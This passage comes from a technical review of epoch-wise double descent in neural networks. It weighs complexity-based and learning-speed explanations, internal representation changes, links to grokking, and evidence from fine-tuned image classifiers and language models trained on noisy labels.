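Giving different parts of a network different amounts of weight decay is more informative. *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) varied the strength of weight decay instead of the number of epochs. Test error followed a double descent as the strength changed, both on CIFAR-10 with label noise and on CIFAR-100 without it. Scaling the decay separately for different parts of the model removed the pattern, much as separate step sizes removed double descent over training time.

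A single strength of weight decay can be enough when all features have the same scale. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) studies certain linear regressions whose inputs vary equally in every direction. It proves that with the best strength of decay, test performance never gets worse as the model or training set grows. In neural networks, tuning the decay reduced the peaks in test error. These results concern model size and sample size, so they don't show that one well-chosen strength would remove a hump over epochs.

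### A defence of the complexity hypothesis

Stephenson and Lee regard the recalculated last layer as a strict counterexample to the EMC hypothesis, because no double descent occurs when that procedure passes the point where it can fit the whole training set. They also argue that the hypothesis predicts a double descent at every noise level, but they saw none below about 2.5%.

The best reply is that the hypothesis allows test error to rise or fall near interpolation, so a curve without a hump doesn't contradict it. This reply works, but it makes the hypothesis much less useful as an explanation, because it can then predict where a hump is likely to be but not explain why only some networks have one.

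Heckel and Yilmaz's linear regression is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Its effective model complexity (EMC) stays far below the number of examples, so under the hypothesis more training should only lower test error. Instead, the error falls, rises and falls again. One could reply that the hypothesis covers only neural networks and natural data.

A defender can also question what the step-size experiments changed. EMC depends on the whole training procedure, including each layer's step size. Slowing the last layer may make the network memorise wrong labels later, over more epochs, or only partly by the time training ends. Any of these could flatten the hump. To rule them out, a researcher would need to compare the two networks at equal training error and check that both eventually fit all their labels.

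Removing the label noise also removes the hump from these classifiers, even though every layer's step size stays the same. So even a perfectly controlled version of the experiment would not show that speeds are the only cause. Each experiment shows that the hump depends on what the researchers changed, and it can depend on several things at once.

### Newer measures of complexity

EMC is hard to test partly because it is hard to measure. Finding it for a single checkpoint means repeating the training procedure on larger and larger datasets until the network can no longer fit them. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, say that this is often impossible in practice, especially for over-parameterised models. They propose a measure based on how similar the model's features are for different inputs:

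FC = 1 − E[cos² α(x, x′)]

FC stands for feature-similarity complexity, and α is the angle between the feature vectors of two random inputs. If the vectors are always parallel, the model has to treat all inputs alike and FC is 0. If they always meet at 60 degrees, FC is 0.75, and if they always meet at right angles, it is 1. For a neural network, the feature vector consists of the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. These derivatives change during training, so Allerbo and Schön average FC over the run, giving more weight to steps that reduce the training loss more.

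They used FC to repeat Belkin and colleagues' experiments on model size. Random Fourier features and random forests still showed a double descent when plotted against FC. Neural networks did not, because beyond a certain size, larger networks had lower complexity. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) similarly reports that as ResNet18 gets larger, its effective dimensionality, another measure of complexity, rises up to the interpolation threshold and then falls. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) warns that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of complexity in non-linear models.

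So a larger network isn't necessarily more complex. The idea that longer training makes a network more complex has more support, since Allerbo and Schön found that complexity typically increases as training proceeds. But they did not study epoch-wise double descent, and they leave tracking complexity closely during training to future work.

Jeffares and colleagues come closer to a test over time. They approximate a network's prediction for an input *x* as a weighted sum of the training labels, plus a term that does not depend on the labels. If s_i(x) is the weight on label *i* and *n* is the number of training examples, the effective number of parameters is

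p = n × average over inputs of Σ_i s_i(x)²

A model that gives every label the weight 1/n has p = 1, and one that copies a single label for each prediction has p = n. Jeffares and colleagues calculated p separately for training and test inputs. As they increased the width of networks trained to tell cats from dogs, p kept rising on the training inputs but fell on the test inputs past the interpolation threshold. The two values also moved apart within single runs that showed grokking, as test error fell. EMC can't capture this difference because it depends only on how well a procedure fits its training data.

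A useful experiment would be to measure p on test inputs during an epoch-wise double descent. If the weights s_i(x) are roughly independent of the noise in the labels, that noise adds variance to a prediction in proportion to Σ_i s_i(x)². If p peaked with the hump and then fell, that would support a revised complexity explanation. If p kept rising, like the variance in Heckel and Yilmaz's CNN, something else would have to explain the second descent.

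### Which explanation fits better?

Unequal learning speeds explain the second descent better than EMC does. They account for double descent in models that never interpolate, and interventions based on them worked in two kinds of image classifier. EMC is still useful for predicting when the hump appears in networks trained with label noise, and for explaining why small networks often don't have one.

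The two ideas are also compatible. Fitting wrong labels makes a network's test error worse, but this harm probably levels off once the network has fitted nearly all of them. If the network is still learning something useful then, test error can start to fall. Test error would therefore peak close to interpolation, as the 2019 experiments found, even though rising complexity did not bring it down.

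This combined explanation is plausible, but the experiments so far test only parts of it. A direct test would change the relative speeds of the layers while keeping the epoch of interpolation fixed, then move that epoch while keeping the relative speeds fixed. If changing the speeds shrank the hump and moving the epoch only shifted it, that would be strong evidence for the explanation.

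## What changes inside the network during the dip and the second rise?

During the dip, an image classifier starts to misclassify test images it used to get right, and many stay misclassified until the end of training. The second rise comes mostly from the classifier learning to classify other images correctly. Meanwhile, the network's later layers begin to process wrongly labelled training images differently from correctly labelled ones of the same class. Researchers have found several other internal changes at about the same time, but most have only been shown to correlate with the dip and second rise.

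### Which test images the network loses and gains

Stern and colleagues define the forget fraction, F_e, as the share of the test set that a network gets right at epoch *e* but wrong at the end of training. The learned fraction, L_e, is the share it gets wrong at epoch *e* but right at the end, so the final accuracy is acc(e) + L_e − F_e.

These scores can show whether a network recovers by relearning what it lost. Suppose it classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly at the early peak, 73 at the bottom of the dip and 78 at the end. Suppose also that it loses ten images and gains three during the dip, then gains five and loses none during the second rise. Those five could be images it lost in the dip or images it had never classified correctly.

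| | The five are relearned | The five are new |
|---|---|---|
| Forget fraction, measured from the early peak | 5% | 10% |
| Learned fraction, measured from the early peak | 3% | 8% |
| Right at the early peak and at the end | 75 | 70 |
| Right at the bottom of the dip and at the end | 73 | 73 |
| Final accuracy | 78% | 78% |

The accuracy curve is the same whether the network relearns images it forgot during the dip or learns new ones. The two cases differ in the number of images the network classifies correctly both at that point in training and at the end. During the dip, this number falls from 75 to 73 if the network later relearns the forgotten images, and rises from 70 to 73 if it learns new ones.

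Stern and colleagues plotted this last quantity for networks trained with label noise, and it dipped much less than accuracy did. They conclude that the examples gained in the second rise often differ from those lost in the dip, and that the network had misclassified most of the gained examples before. Stern and Weinshall (2024) had made a stronger claim in an earlier paper, *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge*, that the second rise comes from learning new patterns rather than relearning old ones. The weaker claim seems safer, since the networks probably relearned some of what they had lost.

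Some forgetting is noise, because the prediction for an image near the boundary between two classes can change from one checkpoint to the next. F_e is therefore rarely zero. But many of the test images that the final networks got wrong had been classified correctly for a large part of training, which random changes would not explain.

Forgetting without a dip depends on the size of the network and of its training set. When Stern and colleagues trained three sizes of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, on ImageNet, all three had similar accuracy, but the larger ones forgot more. Stern and Weinshall found that a ResNet18 trained on only 10% of CIFAR-100 forgot much more than one trained on most of it. Forgetting is therefore common, and a dip appears only when losses outpace gains for a while. (The earlier checkpoints still classify the lost images correctly, so combining saved models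 can recover some of them.)

### How clean and noisy signals separate

Kubo and colleagues looked inside the seven-layer network they trained with 30% label noise. Its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000 and then fell.

Kubo and colleagues also trained a five-layer and a three-layer network for a million epochs each. Neither had a second descent, and only the three-layer network's test loss rose. By the end, all three networks fitted the correct and the wrong labels about equally well, so memorising wrong labels is not enough to cause a second descent. They describe the three results as consistent with the 2019 experiments, but the match is imperfect because in 2019 the medium networks had a lasting rise and the smallest ones improved throughout.

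To memorise a wrong label, a network has to give different outputs to similar images. Two photographs of frogs may look much alike, but one of them has the label "truck". To find out where in the network such images part ways, Kubo and colleagues calculated a cosine similarity for each class and each hidden layer:

CS = (S_clean · S_noisy) / (‖S_clean‖ ‖S_noisy‖)

For the frog class, S_clean is the layer's average activation over frogs labelled "frog", and S_noisy is its average over frogs with any other label. If the two averages point in the same direction, CS is 1. In a layer with two neurons, averages of (3, 1) and (6, 2) give a CS of 1, while (3, 1) and (1, 3) give 0.6.

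The similarity fell during training, most of all in the layers closest to the output. The fall began around epoch 1,000 in the seven-layer and five-layer networks. In the three-layer network it began around epoch 30,000 and was weaker. In each case the fall coincided with a steep drop in the loss on the wrong labels, so this separation is probably how the networks memorise them.

Separation may be necessary for the second descent, as Kubo and colleagues suggest, but it can't be sufficient. The separation began about 6,000 epochs before the test loss started to fall. The five-layer network also separated the two groups about as well as the seven-layer one but never had a second descent.

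In the two deeper networks, correctly classified test images produced activations much like those of correctly labelled training images, and misclassified test images produced activations like those of wrongly labelled training images. Kubo and colleagues take this as a sign of two distinct pathways. Part of the result follows from how the images were sorted, though, because a misclassified frog and a mislabelled frog both end up with an output other than "frog". The layers just before the output therefore have to represent both differently from ordinary frogs.

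### One very large activation

Around epoch 7,000, when the seven-layer network's test loss began to fall, one neuron in its second hidden layer started to respond far more strongly than the other 2,047. Kubo and colleagues compared its activation with the root mean square activation of the others in the layer and counted a ratio above 10 as a "large activation". The same neuron, number 1,462, stood out for all ten classes.

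Large language models also contain a few extreme activations. Kubo and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues in which removing a single weight responsible for these activations did more damage than removing thousands of ordinary weights. Kubo and colleagues propose that the large activation compresses the common visual patterns into a small part of the network. The rest could then memorise wrong labels without disturbing predictions on new images.

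The evidence for this proposal is mostly timing. The neuron's average response varied with the true class of the image but hardly at all with the assigned label, but this would be true of any neuron that responds to image content, because the wrong labels are random and each one covers a mixture of true classes. The two smaller networks also developed large activations, shortly before epoch 1,000,000, but showed no second descent. Their training ended soon afterwards, so the descent might have come later. A direct test would be to silence the neuron and see whether test performance drops more than when other neurons are silenced, but Kubo and colleagues report no such experiment.

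### Smoothness around the training images

The 2019 comparison with polynomials suggests that a large network might fit each wrong label with a narrow spike and leave the surrounding predictions alone. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* reports the opposite. Its measure of sharpness is

J = average over training examples of ‖∂(loss)/∂x‖

where *x* is the input image. If J is large, a tiny change to the pixels changes the loss a lot. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, J went through its own double descent during training, at the same widths as the test error. A measure of curvature behaved similarly.

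Part of the late fall in J could reflect the network's growing confidence. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the network's score multiplied by (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability given to the training label. When *p* grows from 0.90 to 0.99, J falls tenfold even if the score is as sensitive to the pixels as before.

The comparison between networks of different sizes is more informative, because it also includes slightly altered versions of each training image. The largest networks predicted the training label across a wide region around the image, rather than only in a narrow spike, even when that label was wrong.

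Two experiments show that smoothness alone does not improve test performance. In the first, 80% of the training images in 20 of CIFAR-100's classes had wrong labels. Larger networks became smoother around all the training images, but test error showed a double descent over model size only in the untouched classes. In the second, every CIFAR-10 training label was wrong. Larger networks again became smoother, but their accuracy stayed close to chance.

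Smoothness therefore seems to help only where the nearby labels are correct. This may explain why many forgotten test images stay forgotten. They could lie close to mislabelled training images, whose wrong labels now cover a wide region. The second rise would then come from a better fit around correctly labelled images. To check this, researchers would have to compare each forgotten image with its nearest neighbours in the training set.

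### Shape and texture

Iwase and colleagues asked whether the dip reflects a shift between shape and texture cues. They took pairs of images that share a shape and pairs that share a texture, and measured how similarly each neuron in ResNet18's final convolutional layer responded to the two images in a pair. From this they estimated the proportion of neurons that encode shape and the proportion that encode texture. They correlated these proportions with test error during a training run with 20% label noise.

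| Epochs | Correlation of test error with shape | Correlation of test error with texture |
|---|---|---|
| 2–12, first descent | 0.90 | −0.83 |
| 12–41, dip | 0.77 | −0.80 |
| 41–1,000, second descent | −0.03 | 0.12 |

The relationship disappears in the second descent, so a shift between shape and texture does not explain the recovery. It is also unreliable before that. At 60% label noise, the correlations changed sign, to −0.56 for shape and 0.60 for texture over the first two phases. The signs also reversed in MobileNetV2, another convolutional network, and EfficientNetB0 showed almost no correlation. With clean labels, the shape and texture proportions still rose and fell, although test error had no hump.

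High correlations within a phase are weak evidence because any two quantities that change steadily over the same epochs are strongly correlated. The opposite signs for shape and texture also come partly from the scoring method, which divides a fixed total between shape, texture and everything else. Iwase and colleagues doubt that either cue causes double descent. If learning one cue and then the other were responsible, they would expect the two to peak at different times, but one mirrors the other. They suspect that whatever causes double descent also affects which features the network extracts.

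### Separating the features from the last layer

Chou and colleagues divide a network into two parts:

f(x) = W φ(x)

The encoder φ turns an image into a list of features (512 numbers in ResNet18), and the readout W, the last layer, turns those features into a score for each class. Researchers trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs with 0%, 10% and 20% label noise, saving about 200 checkpoints per run. At each checkpoint, they measured how good the features were and how well the readout used them.

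One of their measures is a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, train a new last layer with strong weight decay, and record its accuracy. If the probe is much more accurate than the network itself, the features contain information that the network's original last layer doesn't use.

Another measure, the critical dimension, shows how easily the features separate the classes. They project the features onto N random dimensions and calculate p(N), the probability that a flat boundary still separates two classes. Then

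N_crit = Σ_N (1 − p(N))

If two classes were always separable in 20 or more random dimensions and never in fewer, N_crit would be 19. A lower value means more of the possible readouts would work well.

The third measure, alignment, compares two tables of similarities between images. One contains the inner products of their features, and the other records which images share a label. Alignment is high when images with the same label have similar features. Under simplifying assumptions, including a frozen encoder, squared loss and a readout that starts at zero, the unscaled version of this measure is proportional to how fast the readout's loss would initially fall. Alignment therefore indicates which set of labels the current features make easiest to learn.

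With label noise, the probe was more accurate than the network's own readout on both training and test images. The paper does not specify whether the probe was trained on clean or noisy labels, and training on clean labels would give it an advantage. During the dip, the probe's accuracy stopped improving, N_crit rose and alignment with the labels fell. During the second rise, the features of the training images became more closely aligned with the noisy labels than with the correct ones. None of these patterns appeared without label noise.

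Chou and colleagues conclude that the features deteriorate during the dip, while Stephenson and Lee found that recalculating the last layer removed the hump. Both can be true, because a last layer fitted to the features depends on the best available boundary, while N_crit depends on how well typical boundaries work.

To illustrate the difference, suppose two classes are centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), each normally distributed with a horizontal standard deviation of 1. A vertical boundary between them classifies 97.7% of points correctly, whatever their vertical spread. The best boundary at 45 degrees classifies 92% correctly when the vertical standard deviation is also 1, but only 65% when it is 5. More vertical spread therefore makes most boundaries less accurate without affecting the best one. Features can deteriorate in the same way during a dip and still allow a last layer to classify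 accurately.

The second half of Chou and colleagues' account is less convincing. They say wrong labels come to dominate the readout's learning after the dip, but test accuracy is rising at that point, so their measurements describe continued memorisation better than they explain the recovery. The measurements do fit the separation that Kubo and colleagues saw. If mislabelled images move away from the rest of their true class in the later layers, the features of the training images will increasingly follow the assigned labels.

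A comparison of networks of different sizes also suggests that much of the damage is in the last layer. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared pairs of representations with a measure called information imbalance. For each image, they find its nearest neighbour in representation A and look up how that neighbour ranks by distance in representation B:

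Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × average rank in B

A value near 0 means that neighbours in A are still neighbours in B, and a value near 1 means that A doesn't help predict which images are neighbours in B. In large networks, moderate noise in the training labels had little effect on how informative the hidden features were, but it did affect how informative the class scores were. When Umar and colleagues trained the same large network twice on the same noisy labels from different starting weights, the two sets of class scores predicted each other poorly.

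These results describe networks after training, so they don't show what happens during a dip. They are compatible with the alignment results because Umar and colleagues used test images, whose labels the network hasn't memorised, while the alignment with noisy labels comes from training images.

### Is the second rise the same process as grokking?

In grokking, test accuracy also rises late in training, but usually without an early peak or dip. The standard examples are small tasks with an exact rule and correct labels. Chou and colleagues studied three of them: adding numbers modulo 113, combining permutations of five objects, and finding the parity of three hidden bits among 40.

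Chou and colleagues found that features improve much earlier in grokking than a common explanation suggests. Under that explanation, the network first fits its training set with nearly fixed features and learns useful features only later. Depending on the task and architecture, about 20 to 80% of the total fall in N_crit on training examples, and about 5 to 50% on test examples, happened before test accuracy began to rise. The features were also better aligned with the labels on training examples than on test examples, and this gap closed as the network generalised. So the readout seems to have fitted the training set before the features were good enough for new examples.

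N_crit therefore falls during the long wait before grokking but rises during the dip in a noisy image classifier. This is good evidence that the two delays involve different internal changes, although the double descent result comes from one architecture and one dataset.

Reported cases of grokking also differ in what happens inside the network. In one earlier example, a network learns handwritten digits from only 1,000 images, with starting weights several times larger than usual. Chou and colleagues reproduced it and found that the network's features got worse before test accuracy rose, as in the double descent runs. Final accuracy was only about 80%, and the delay disappeared with normal starting weights and more training images. They regard this case as a product of poor training conditions, and they say much the same of double descent caused by label noise.

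### Patterns learned at different speeds

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, argue that both phenomena come from the same learning process. In their model, a network consists of several patterns, and each pattern correctly classifies a growing share of the training examples:

p_i(t) = γ_i / (1 + e^(−α_i (t − b_i)))

Here γ_i is the largest share that pattern *i* reaches, α_i is its learning speed, and b_i is the time at which it reaches half that share. Training accuracy is the chance that at least one pattern works, 1 − Π(1 − p_i). Each pattern also has a score g_i for how well it carries over to test examples. If several patterns cover an example, the model averages their scores, unless one is "preferred", in which case it uses only that pattern's score.

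This explanation involves three patterns: a fast heuristic that generalises well, a slightly slower overfitting pattern that generalises badly, and a slow preferred pattern that generalises well. In the illustration below, their generalisation scores are 0.9, 0 and 1, and the overfitting pattern eventually covers the whole training set. The columns differ only in the largest share of the set that the heuristic and the slow pattern each cover.

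| Test accuracy once the network has learned | Heuristic reaches 80%, slow pattern 60% | Heuristic reaches 2%, slow pattern 100% |
|---|---|---|
| The heuristic | 72% | 1.8% |
| The overfitting pattern as well | 36% | 0.9% |
| The slow pattern as well | 74% | 100% |

The first column shows double descent and the second shows grokking. The second column also has an early peak and a dip, but they are too small to notice on an ordinary plot.

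Davies and colleagues found such a bump in a real grokking run. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, where guessing is right about 1% of the time. The network learned early that zero divided by anything is zero. This rule covers about 1% of the problems, so it could raise test accuracy to roughly 2%.

Accuracy on the other problems then fell below chance. For any other dividend, each divisor gives a different answer, so a network that repeats an answer it has seen with that dividend will get every test problem wrong. The early peak and dip are real, but the dip depends on this property of division, not on wrong labels.

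The pattern model shows that one process could produce both curves, but it doesn't explain much about why, because it assumes the order in which patterns are learned, how well each one generalises, and that the network ends up preferring the slow one. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) makes the related criticism that this and several other explanations of grokking may make sense intuitively but lack a rigorous mathematical analysis of how neural networks train.

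Davies and colleagues also predicted that grokking, like double descent, would occur as model size increases, and they observed this. They trained transformers of different widths for 400,000 steps on the division task. As width increased, test loss fell, rose sharply around the point where the models could fit the training set, and fell again. This result supports a connection between grokking and double descent, but it doesn't identify the patterns inside the network.

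### Fitting first and compressing later

de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, propose that networks first fit their training data quickly and then slowly discard unnecessary detail. They use mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If X is the input, Y the label and T the output of a hidden layer, a good representation should make this quantity small:

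I(T; X) − β I(T; Y)

I(T; X) measures how much information the layer retains about the input, I(T; Y) measures how much it retains about the label, and β sets their relative weight. In the second phase, I(T; X) should fall while I(T; Y) stays roughly constant.

The experiments used two-layer transformers trained on modular division and on combining permutations, without label noise or weight decay. On division, training error almost vanished after about 5,000 steps, but test accuracy reached its maximum only after about 100,000. The mutual information I(T; X) peaked near 5,000 steps and stopped changing near 100,000. On permutations, test error fell, rose markedly and then fell again. This second fall and the decline in I(T; X) both began at around 100,000 steps.

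de Mello Koch and Ghosh conclude that grokking, double descent and compression share the same time scales. But their grokking curve and their double descent curve show test performance in the same run, so these two were bound to agree. Only the mutual information is a separate measurement. It suggests that compression accompanies late generalisation on these two tasks, and they did not measure it in an image classifier with noisy labels.

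There is also reason to expect image classifiers trained with random wrong labels to differ from networks trained on arithmetic. In arithmetic, a network can replace memorised answers with a general rule and still fit its whole training set. No general rule produces random wrong labels, so a classifier that continues to fit them during its second rise has to retain enough detail to recognise each mislabelled image. This limits how much it can compress.

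### Shared cause or shared shape?

A late improvement in test error can come from something much simpler than either image features or arithmetic rules. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking occurs in linear regression with weight decay, even when the labels contain no noise. Their model has more weights than training examples, so some directions in the space of weights have no effect on any training prediction. Along these directions only weight decay changes the weights:

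θ(t) = (1 − ηλ)^t θ(0)

Here η is the step size and λ is the strength of weight decay. The model fits its training set quickly, but the random starting weights in these directions keep adding error to its test predictions until they decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, the weights halve about every 6,900 steps. With λ ten times smaller, they take about 69,000 steps to halve.

In the simplest version, the correct output is always zero. If the features also vary equally in every direction and the steps are small, test error can only fall, so test performance can take a long time to improve but never dips. Jeffares and colleagues describe a related cause in one of their grokking examples, where large starting weights make the predictions far too big and training has to shrink them.

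Similar curves are therefore weak evidence of a common cause, and making the same change in both settings is more informative. Weight decay, for example, seems to affect them differently. Stronger weight decay brings the late improvement sooner in Xu and colleagues' regression, but it could prevent the second descent altogether in Pezeshki and colleagues' ResNet18s. Davies and colleagues acknowledge this difference and speculate that weight decay mainly hinders memorisation in grokking. Grokking does not require weight decay, since de Mello Koch and Ghosh saw it without any.

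The best evidence for a shared cause comes from experiments that changed how fast different layers learn. Davies and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Liu and colleagues in which a small model generalised sooner when its first layer learned faster than its later ones. Slowing the later layers, which also narrows the gap in speed, removed the temporary rise in test error in image classifiers trained on noisy labels.

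A stronger test would start with a task that shows grokking and gradually add wrong labels and easy heuristics until test performance has a clear early peak and dip. At each stage, researchers could vary how fast the encoder learns relative to the readout, without changing when the network fits its training set. If grokking and epoch-wise double descent have the same cause, the same difference in speed should predict the delay at every stage, and N_crit should change in the same direction. If they only look alike, the effect of the speeds should weaken or reverse at some stage.

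## Does a fine-tuned model dip and recover on the task it is trained for?

Fine-tuned image classifiers can go through all three phases of epoch-wise double descent when the new training labels contain errors and training lasts for hundreds or thousands of epochs. Few studies follow fine-tuning for that long. The closest results for language models show either rising loss with steady accuracy or a fall in accuracy without a recovery.

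### How fine-tuning changes the three phases

Fine-tuning starts with a model that already has useful features. The new dataset is usually small, training lasts only a few epochs, and the learning rate usually decays towards zero. Each of these conditions could hide or remove part of the dip and recovery.

Heckel and Yilmaz's linear regression shows what existing features might do. Their model learns one feature quickly and one slowly, and both coefficients start at zero. Pretraining would start them closer to their true values. If coefficient *i* starts at a_i, feature *i* contributes

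U_i = σ_i² (θ_i − a_i)² p² + (σ²/n) (1 − p)²

to the test error, where p is the share of the remaining gap that the model has yet to close. Pretraining shrinks the first term, which is the missing signal. It leaves the second term alone, because the noise comes from the new training set.

In the earlier worked example, the error fell to 3.23, rose to 3.83 and fell again to 3.06. Now suppose pretraining has already closed 80% of the gap for one of the two features. The error then starts at 2.34, and the rest of the curve depends on which feature it was:

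- If it was the slow feature, the error falls to about 1.15 by step 15 and then rises towards 4. There is no second descent, because the model has almost nothing useful left to learn slowly.
- If it was the fast feature, the error rises almost immediately, reaches 3.83 at step 77 and falls to 3.06 by step 670. The second descent survives, but the first one is too small to notice.

So pretraining could remove either descent. Nobody has established which case better describes real pretrained networks, and both could occur in different layers of the same network.

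A model needs fewer updates to memorise a small dataset, so a dip could come early. A small dataset also contains fewer correctly labelled examples for the model to learn from late in training, which could weaken the recovery.

Short training runs are probably the biggest obstacle to seeing a second descent in fine-tuned language models. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) reports that Olmo 3 was fine-tuned for two epochs and DeepSeek-R1 for two or three, while two projects with small reasoning datasets used 5 and 15. In the paper's own experiments, a model predicted 79% of its training tokens correctly after two epochs and needed about 32 epochs to reach 100%. In the noisy image classifiers, the second descent came only once the network had fitted most of its training set. If language models behave similarly, a two-epoch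 run ends much too soon to show a second descent.

Short runs can still show a decline. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a fine-tuned code model scored 0.012 lower on the programming benchmark MBPP+ after three epochs than after two, with a 95% interval of 0.001 to 0.024. That may be the start of a dip, but the comparison stops at epoch three, so it can't show whether the score would recover.

The common cosine schedule lowers the learning rate smoothly to zero, so the final quarter of a run accounts for only about 2.5% of the learning rate summed over all steps. A model that is in a dip at that point may stay there. The schedule also makes runs of different lengths hard to compare. After four epochs, an eight-epoch run is still at half its maximum learning rate, whereas a four-epoch run has reached zero. Results from separate runs of one, two, four and eight epochs therefore don't form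 a single training curve.

### Image classifiers that do recover

Iwase and colleagues saw a dip and recovery in a fine-tuned ResNet18 that they used to study shape and texture. The network started from ImageNet parameters and went through all three phases in 1,000 epochs of training with 20% label noise. It reached the dip sooner than the same network trained from random parameters, and they attribute this to its training error falling faster.

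*Frozen Overparameterization* (Dar, Luzi and Baraniuk, 2022) studied fine-tuning more systematically. Dar and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18, a DenseNet-121 (a convolutional network with many connections between its layers) and a vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with no added label noise. They then fine-tuned these networks for 8,000 epochs on small subsets of other image collections, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, usually with 20% of the new labels wrong. They kept the learning rate constant at 0.00001 because a decaying rate might distort the curves they wanted to study.

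Several choices affected whether the dip appeared:

- **Size of the new dataset.** Fine-tuned networks showed a clear double descent only when the new dataset was large enough. On some small datasets, a network trained from scratch had a double descent and a fine-tuned one did not.
- **Label noise.** ResNet-18 needed wrong labels in the new dataset, but not in the original one. DenseNet and the vision transformer sometimes showed the pattern on clean labels, in one case with only 640 training images.
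- **Size of the original dataset.** Pretraining on more images could shrink or remove the dip in ResNet and DenseNet. More often, it only delayed the point where the network had fitted its new training set.
- **Frozen layers.** Freezing a layer means keeping its pretrained parameters fixed. Freezing many layers removed the double descent even when the new dataset was large.

Dar and colleagues plot the errors as curves but do not list the heights of the peak, dip and recovery, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with that in other studies.

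They interpret pretraining as a form of regularisation, meaning anything that discourages a network from fitting noise. This fits the result for frozen layers, since a network with few adjustable layers may be unable to memorise its wrong labels. It explains the small-dataset result less obviously, because a small set should be easy to memorise. A pretrained network may be able to fit a few hundred images without changing its features much, so that memorising a few wrong labels does little harm to its other predictions.

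Pretraining has no fixed effect on when a dip should appear. Iwase and colleagues compared a pretrained start with a random one and found that pretraining brought the dip forward. Dar and colleagues compared networks pretrained on more or less data and found that more pretraining data delayed interpolation. These results don't contradict each other, because the comparisons differ. Dar and colleagues also found that networks trained from scratch fitted the data sometimes before and sometimes after the fine-tuned ones.

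These experiments show that starting from a pretrained network doesn't prevent epoch-wise double descent. But the training was very long for fine-tuning. Training for 8,000 epochs on 1,000 images in ten classes takes roughly 60,000 parameter updates, while two epochs on 5,000 examples in batches of 16 take about 625.

### Noisy labels in language models

BERT, an early transformer language model, goes through three phases when fine-tuned on noisy labels. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) trained it to find names of people, places and organisations in news text, with 0 to 50% of the training labels wrong. They measured F1, which combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of real names the model finds.

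The training and validation scores rose quickly, then levelled off for several epochs while BERT ignored the wrong labels. BERT then memorised those labels, and the validation score fell. With clean labels, the score did not fall however long training continued. The paper describes memorisation as the last phase and reports no second rise.

The flat stretch seems to come from pretraining. A randomly initialised BERT scored lower and had no such stretch. With 30% label noise, the pretrained model's validation score during the flat stretch was only 0.9% below its score with clean labels. The pretrained model also forgot fewer training examples after learning them, about 3% compared with about 10% for the randomly initialised one.

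A long plateau could postpone the dip beyond the end of an ordinary run. But the plateau may depend on the kind of labelling error. *NoiseBench* (2024) compared simulated errors in the same kind of task with real ones from crowd workers, automatic labelling and language models. The fine-tuned models memorised the real errors immediately and the simulated ones only after a delay. Real errors probably follow patterns that a model can learn, such as always confusing a sports team with its city. If so, the model would also repeat them on test examples, and further training might not correct them. Experiments with random wrong labels may therefore overstate how likely both the early plateau and any later recovery are in practice.

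Labels from a weaker model are another natural source of errors. Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo3-7B on mathematical solutions written by Qwen3-0.6B, a model less than a tenth of its size. With training fixed at 6,400 updates, average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks rose from 2.2% for one epoch on 6,400 solutions to 21.6% for 32 epochs on 200 solutions. With 25,600 updates, it rose from 3.8% for one epoch to 20.8% for 16 epochs, and was 20.2% for 32. None of these results shows a clear dip followed by a recovery.

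They compare the lower peak at the larger number of updates with earlier experiments by Burns and colleagues, in which a strong model trained on a weak model's labels could at first outperform its teacher and then get worse with longer training. That would be an early peak and a decline, but again with no second rise.

### Stable accuracy with a rising loss

In language models that write out their reasoning, test loss can rise for many epochs without a matching fall in accuracy. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, call this over-memorisation. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

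perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on 10,000 mathematical problems with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. After 20 epochs, test perplexity had risen to 16, which corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Yet accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, was still above 70%. Perplexity began to rise sooner when they used higher learning rates or trained all the model's parameters.

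Perplexity can get worse without accuracy falling because a problem usually has many valid solutions. Perplexity depends on the probability the model assigns to one particular written solution, while accuracy depends only on the final answer. A model that has become very confident in its own way of solving a problem will assign low probability to a differently worded solution, even if both reach the right answer.

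Results on two other tasks, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and HumanEval (a programming test), look a little like double descent. Epoch 0 is the model before fine-tuning.

| | Epoch 0 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 6 | Epoch 8 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA perplexity | 4.80 | 4.51 | 7.47 | 14.77 | 30.08 | 40.53 |
| GPQA accuracy | 5.4% | 21.6% | 22.3% | 25.0% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
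| HumanEval perplexity | 1.66 | 1.82 | 2.13 | 2.58 | 3.26 | 4.08 |
| HumanEval accuracy | 37.8% | 47.0% | 48.2% | 50.6% | 48.2% | 50.6% |

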